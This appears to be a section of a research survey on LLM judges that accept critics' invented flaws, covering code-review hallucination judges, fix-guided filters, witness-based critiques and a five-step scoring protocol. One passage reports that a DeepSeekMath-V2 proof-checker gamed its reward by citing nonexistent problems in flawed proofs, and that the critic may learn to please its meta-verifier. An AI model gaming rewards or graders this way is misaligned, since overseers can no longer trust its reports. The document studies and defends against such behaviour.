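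Yielding to pressure is probably not the main reason that judges accept invented flaws. A single counterargument changed about 19% of two-way verdicts on items chosen for their difficulty. In Jain and colleagues' study, judges typically accepted over 75% of invalid feedback without anyone pressing them. The tasks are too different to compare directly, but a gap that large suggests that most of those judges checked the feedback badly or not at all.

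## Checking each claim before it earns credit

If judges accept invented flaws mostly because they check them badly or not at all, the natural remedy is to make checking a required step. Several groups have built such a step, mainly for code and mathematics, where a test or counterexample can often settle a claim.

### Comparing a review comment with the code

At the software company Atlassian, a model reviews proposed code changes. *HalluJudge* (Tantithamthavorn, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses a second model to judge whether the reviewer's comments are grounded in the *diff*, the record of which lines a change adds and removes. The judge has no reference comment to compare with. It counts a claim as grounded only if the diff fully supports it, and it labels the whole comment hallucinated if any claim is ungrounded.

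One comment recommended calling `isPresent()` on a value, which works only if the value is a Java `Optional`. But the new code called `.length()` on the same value, and `Optional` has no such method, so the recommended call would not compile. Similarly, the early return in the mean function shows that the empty-list claim is false.

The researchers tried four strategies:

- *Direct assessment* gives the judge a definition and asks for a score from 0 (fully aligned with the diff) to 4 (completely misaligned), with an explanation.
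- *Few-shot assessment* adds five worked examples, one for each score.
- *Multi-step reasoning* tells the judge to trace every claim to specific lines, then look for support, conflicts and missing context.
- *Tree of thoughts* has the judge look for evidence that the comment is aligned, then for evidence that it isn't. The judge also maps claims to lines and considers what lies outside the diff before it weighs the results.

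The labeled data consists of 143 comments that three models wrote on 97 code changes. Two researchers independently compared each comment with the diff, and a third settled disagreements. They labeled 32 comments hallucinated and 111 sound. Agreement between the first two researchers had a kappa of 0.78 to 0.84.

| Strategy | F1, Gemini 3 Pro | F1, GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Tree of thoughts | 0.85 | 0.76 |
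| Direct | 0.82 | 0.75 |
| Multi-step | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| Few-shot | 0.79 | 0.67 |

The paper's summary pairs the F1 of 0.85 with a cost of $0.009 per assessment, but the two figures come from different strategies. With Gemini, direct assessment costs $0.009 and tree of thoughts about $0.014. Averaging the scores from all four strategies gave an F1 of 0.81, lower than tree of thoughts alone.

These scores don't show how many hallucinated comments the judge accepted. The best recall is also 0.85, which no count out of 32 comments can give (27 gives 0.84 and 28 gives 0.88), so the scores apparently average over hallucinated and sound comments. If the average weights the two groups equally, a recall of 0.85 means that *a* − *f* is 0.70, which is good. If it weights every comment equally, 0.85 only means that 85% of the verdicts were right, and a judge that approves everything would get 78% right.

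Tantithamthavorn and colleagues also compared the verdicts with developers' thumbs-up and thumbs-down reactions to 557 comments in everyday use. The reported alignment of 67%, for direct assessment with Gemini, is the average of two figures. 69% of the comments the judge passed had a thumbs-up, and the judge passed 65% of the comments with a thumbs-up. But developers liked 66% of the rated comments, so a judge that passed everything would score 66% and 100%, averaging 83%. These figures also imply that the judge passed about 58% of the disliked comments, not far below its 65% for the liked ones.

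That weak relationship doesn't prove that the judge was wrong. A developer may dislike a true comment because it is trivial, or like a false one because it sounds right and they haven't checked it. The researchers mention politeness as another reason for a thumbs-up.

Grounding also differs slightly from truth. The judge receives only the diff, so a correct warning that a change will break a function in another file could count as ungrounded. The judge also scores whole comments, so the critique of the mean function, which makes two true claims and two false ones, would probably get a 2, for "partially aligned". Submitting the claims one at a time would avoid lumping them together.

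### Running the critic's own fix

A critic that claims a program has a fault can also propose a repair. Running the repaired program alongside the original gives evidence about whether the fault is real. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* applies this idea to reviewers that reject correct programs.

In the study, five models reviewed a correct and a buggy program for each of more than 700 programming tasks. When GPT-4o was asked only for a verdict, it rejected 26% of the correct programs in HumanEval, one of the three task sets. The figure rose to 59% when the prompt also asked for an explanation and to 73% when it asked for a fix as well. The longer prompts also led GPT-4o to accept fewer buggy programs, so they made it stricter rather than more accurate.

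Each reason for rejecting a correct program is an invented flaw. The researchers sorted 4,190 of these reasons. About 48% were broad claims that the algorithm was wrong, often without a counterexample, and 14% relied on a requirement that wasn't in the specification. Complaints about style or speed were rare.

Their *fix-guided verification filter* steps in when the reviewer rejects a program and supplies a fix. It runs both versions on the benchmark's tests and on extra tests that GPT-4o writes from the specification, then acts on the results:

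| Original program | Proposed fix | What the filter does |
|---|---|---|
| Passes | Passes, with the same outputs | Changes the verdict to "correct" |
| Passes | Fails | Changes the verdict to "correct" |
| Fails | Passes | Keeps the rejection |
| Fails | Fails | Falls back on the benchmark's tests and asks the reviewer again, up to twice, then keeps the rejection if nothing is settled |

False rejections fell sharply, while the share of buggy programs accepted rose only slightly. These are averages over the five models:

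| Task set | Correct programs rejected: before → after | Buggy programs accepted: before → after |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 54.8% → 16.3% | 3.7% → 4.6% |
| MBPP | 69.0% → 28.9% | 4.4% → 4.5% |
| QuixBugs | 51.0% → 24.0% | 14.5% → 16.5% |

The filter had a large advantage, though, because the benchmark's tests are close to an answer key. Running them on the original programs would clear nearly all the correct ones. The results show that running code is better than reasoning about it, but they don't show how well the filter would do with only the tests GPT-4o wrote.

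The filter also checks only the critic's verdict, not the reasons for it. Suppose a critic rejects the correct version of the mean function, claiming that it crashes on an empty list, and adds a second length check. The original and the revision both pass with identical outputs, so the filter reverses the rejection. On the flawed version, the same fix leaves the wrong divisor in place. Both programs fail, so the rejection stands, along with the false reason for it. If the critic instead corrects the divisor and adds the needless check, the revision passes, which seems to confirm both the real flaw and the invented one.

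This problem also occurs outside toy examples. GPT-4o graded the explanations the models gave when they correctly rejected buggy programs. It found that they described the symptom correctly 91 to 100% of the time, but the type of bug only 38 to 75% of the time.

To score claims, an experimenter could ask for a separate fix for each one and compare the original and fixed functions only on the inputs that the claim concerns. The extra length check changes nothing for an empty list, since both versions return 0. Comparing return values can't test claim 4, that the function alters its input. The obvious fix is to copy the list first, and the return values would be the same whether or not the original function altered the list. The test must instead compare the caller's list before and after the call.

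### Critiques that carry a witness

Marro and colleagues put the burden of proof on the critic, which must supply a witness that a verifier can check with limited effort. Let *q* be the question, *a* the answer, *w* the witness, *V* the verifier and *B* its budget, meaning the effort it may spend. A critique is *valid* if

*Check_V(w; q, a, B) = UPHELD*

The other possible outcomes are "rejected" and "unresolved". The definition requires that the verifier never uphold an invalid witness. This assumes a false-claim acceptance rate of zero, so the rate still has to be measured for any real verifier.

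The empty-list claim fails this check because `mean([])` returns 0. The verifier also needs to know what the specification requires. *Colombo* (2026), which describes a system for automated research, requires a counterexample to meet a claim's assumptions and contradict its conclusion. `mean(["a"])` raises an error, but the specification covers lists of numbers, so the error isn't evidence of a flaw.

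Marro and colleagues tested their scheme on mathematics. Eight models wrote questions, answered one another's questions and criticised the answers. Critics could revise a critique up to five times before submitting it, and the model that wrote the answer could then defend it. The models not involved in the dispute judged it, and people decided when the judges weren't unanimous. Out of about 620 critiques of answers, the judges unanimously upheld 566 and rejected 10, and the other 44 went to people.

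A low rejection rate could mean that critics rarely invented flaws, or that the judges believed the invented ones. People reviewed only the disputed cases, so they couldn't catch an invented flaw that every judge accepted, and unanimous acceptance was common for invalid programming feedback. A further check treated GPT-5.4's judgements as correct and found that the critics' judgements matched them 88 to 96% of the time. As in the earlier studies of agreement, high overall agreement is weak evidence of accuracy on false claims if most claims are true.

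People adjudicated only a few dozen of the 1,897 outcomes used to rank the eight models. Replacing those people with weaker models, even GPT-3.5, could therefore hardly have changed the ranking much, and it barely did. The human work took about 90 hours, or about half an hour per claim if that total covers all 186 claims that people assessed, including those from preliminary experiments.

The scoring rule is also too generous for judging critiques. It upholds a critique that mixes true and false claims if at least one material claim is right. That makes sense when the aim is to find out whether the answer is wrong, but it would give the four-claim critique of the mean function full credit. Judging the critique itself would require a separate witness and verdict for each claim.

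### One alleged error at a time

Judges seem to assess one alleged error more accurately than a whole solution. In *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026) use a *proposer* to search a mathematical solution for possible errors. A *validator* then reads the problem, the full solution and one alleged error, and labels the error "not real", "minor" or "substantial". On research-level problems, gpt-oss-120b ranked a random positive case above a random negative one with probability 0.90 for alleged errors and 0.68 for whole solutions. Minor errors count as negatives along with invented ones, so the 0.90 doesn't measure performance on invented flaws alone.

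Valid solutions serve as flawless controls here, because rejecting one means that the validator accepted a false claim of substantial error. Nie and colleagues therefore measured how many invalid solutions each method could reject while rejecting at most 5% of valid ones:

| Problem set | Votes on the whole solution | Votes on each alleged error | With a specially trained validator |
|---|---|---|---|
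| Putnam100 | 38% | 70% | 90% |
| Hard2Verify | 69% | 85% | 83% |
| FirstProof-Eval | 36% | 58% | 62% |

They chose the rejection thresholds on the same solutions they scored, so all these figures are probably a little high. The method needs many model calls, with 16 votes per alleged error, but on FirstProof-Eval it still did better than whole-solution voting when both used the same number of tokens.

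When no false rejections were allowed, the untrained validator couldn't reject any invalid Putnam solutions. Apparently, it confirmed an alleged error in at least one valid solution on every vote. More votes from the same model can't remove a mistake like that. Training raised the share of invalid solutions the validator could reject under the same limit from 0% to 86%.

Training a critic against this kind of check can also discourage it from inventing flaws. For *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) first rewarded a proof-checking model for giving the same score as an expert. They realised that it could earn the full reward on a flawed proof while citing problems that didn't exist. So they trained a "meta-verifier" on expert ratings to assess whether the cited problems were real and justified the score, and multiplied the reward by its rating. The average rating rose from 0.85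 to 0.96, and the scores remained as accurate as before. But the meta-verifier supplied both the reward and the final ratings, so some of the gain may come from the critic learning to write what the meta-verifier rates highly.

### When no test settles the claim

Suppose an essay argues that cities should make buses free because passenger numbers rose in one town that did. A critic claims that the essay relies on a single town, that it never mentions the cost, and that its argument is weak.

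A judge can check the first two claims against the essay. A sentence about a second town would refute the first, and one about the cost would refute the second. The judge can't settle the third this way, because a grounding check can confirm that the essay gives only one example, but not whether one is enough. The critic could offer a rewritten paragraph as its "fix", but there are no tests to run on the two versions, so the judge would be choosing the one it prefers. A town where free buses failed would only disprove the claim that they always work, which the essay doesn't make.

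Marro and colleagues restrict their method to fields where errors can be shown with checkable evidence, and they caution against using it in subjects such as ethics, creative writing and policy analysis when such evidence is unavailable.

Asking the critic to be more specific can help. "The argument is weak because the town also doubled its bus service that year" contains a factual claim that someone can look up. If it is true, the rise in passengers has another possible explanation. Careful readers may still disagree about how much this weakens the essay. A judge should mark that part as undecided instead of giving credit for sounding reasonable, and people can then rate it separately.

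### A protocol for scoring critiques

These methods can be combined into a five-step procedure. The table applies the steps to the mean function and separates what researchers have tested from what is inferred.

| Step | In the example | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Split the critique into claims | The alleged crash on an empty list becomes a separate claim | Tested |
| 2. Require a quoted location | The critic quotes the line that supposedly crashes | Inference, with mixed results from a related test |
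| 3. Test the claim without the critic's rhetoric | `mean([])` returns 0, so the claim is false | Running code: tested on whole programs. Removing the rhetoric: inference |
| 4. Match the claim to the flaw list | The wrong divisor matches an entry | Matching: tested. Leaving it until after step 3: inference |
| 5. Plant known false claims | The judge also receives "the sum leaves out the first number" | Inference from related experiments |

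The results from Nie and colleagues support splitting, as does the earlier finding that scores built from atomic statements agree better with people than a single rating does. The judge should still see the whole item. Nie and colleagues showed the judge the full problem and solution because earlier work had found that judging pieces in isolation can produce spurious failures.

If the critic must quote the text it objects to, a simple program can confirm that the quoted words appear in the item, which exposes claims about code or passages that don't exist. The program can't show that the objection is right, since the critic can accurately quote a line that performs a division and still be wrong that it will crash. In the HalluJudge tests, the prompt that told the judge to trace each claim to specific lines did slightly worse than direct assessment, although tree of thoughts, which includes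 similar tracing, did best. The judge had to find the lines in those tests, so they don't show what happens when the critic must supply them. When the critic claims that something is missing, there is no line to quote, so it could instead quote the requirement it says the item fails to meet.

**Testing.** The judge should receive a neutral statement, such as "`mean([])` raises an error", without the critic's confidence, its view of how serious the problem is or its account of the code. This should make the judge less likely to check the claim only within the critic's account, as judges did in the debate experiments. *Solver Agent* (2026), a system for calculations in theoretical physics, has a similar design. Its checker restates a claim in its own terms, tries to derive the result by another route and tests special and boundary cases. The witness should stay in the prompt because it is evidence.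 Someone should also spot-check the neutral statements, since the model that writes them could turn "may have trouble with empty lists" into a claim that the code definitely crashes.

If code can settle a claim, the judge should run that code. Otherwise, it should say whether the claim is "true", "false" or "undecided". This question is narrower than the checklist that made some models distrust even valid statistics.

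**Matching.** A judge sees the flaw list only after this step, preferably in a separate call. If it saw the list earlier, it might treat a flaw's absence from the list as proof that the claim is false, as the judges with incomplete document records did. The instructions must also cover errors that follow from other errors. For example, *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) includes a rule in its prompt for matching claims to a reference list that issues raised after a proof's first fatal error don't count as false.

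The experimenter **plants** known false claims among the critic's own, in the same format, and counts how many the judge accepts. The fraction accepted estimates the *f* used in the correction for judge error, and planting true claims gives an estimate of *a* in the same way. Even if the judge accepts none of 100 planted false claims, the true rate at which it accepts false claims could plausibly be as high as 3%.

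Planted claims need careful checking because some that look false are true. For example, `mean([-1])` raises an error because the list has only one element, so the claim "The function raises an error on some lists of negative numbers" is true. Planted claims should also be about as plausible as the critic's own invented flaws, so each critic needs its own set.

The model calls are fairly cheap. Checking 1,000 critiques with four claims each would cost about $36 at the price of HalluJudge's direct assessment with Gemini, or $576 with 16 votes per claim. Human time is likely to cost far more. Checking 100 planted claims would take 50 hours at half an hour per claim, as in the mathematics experiment, though claims about short programs should take much less.
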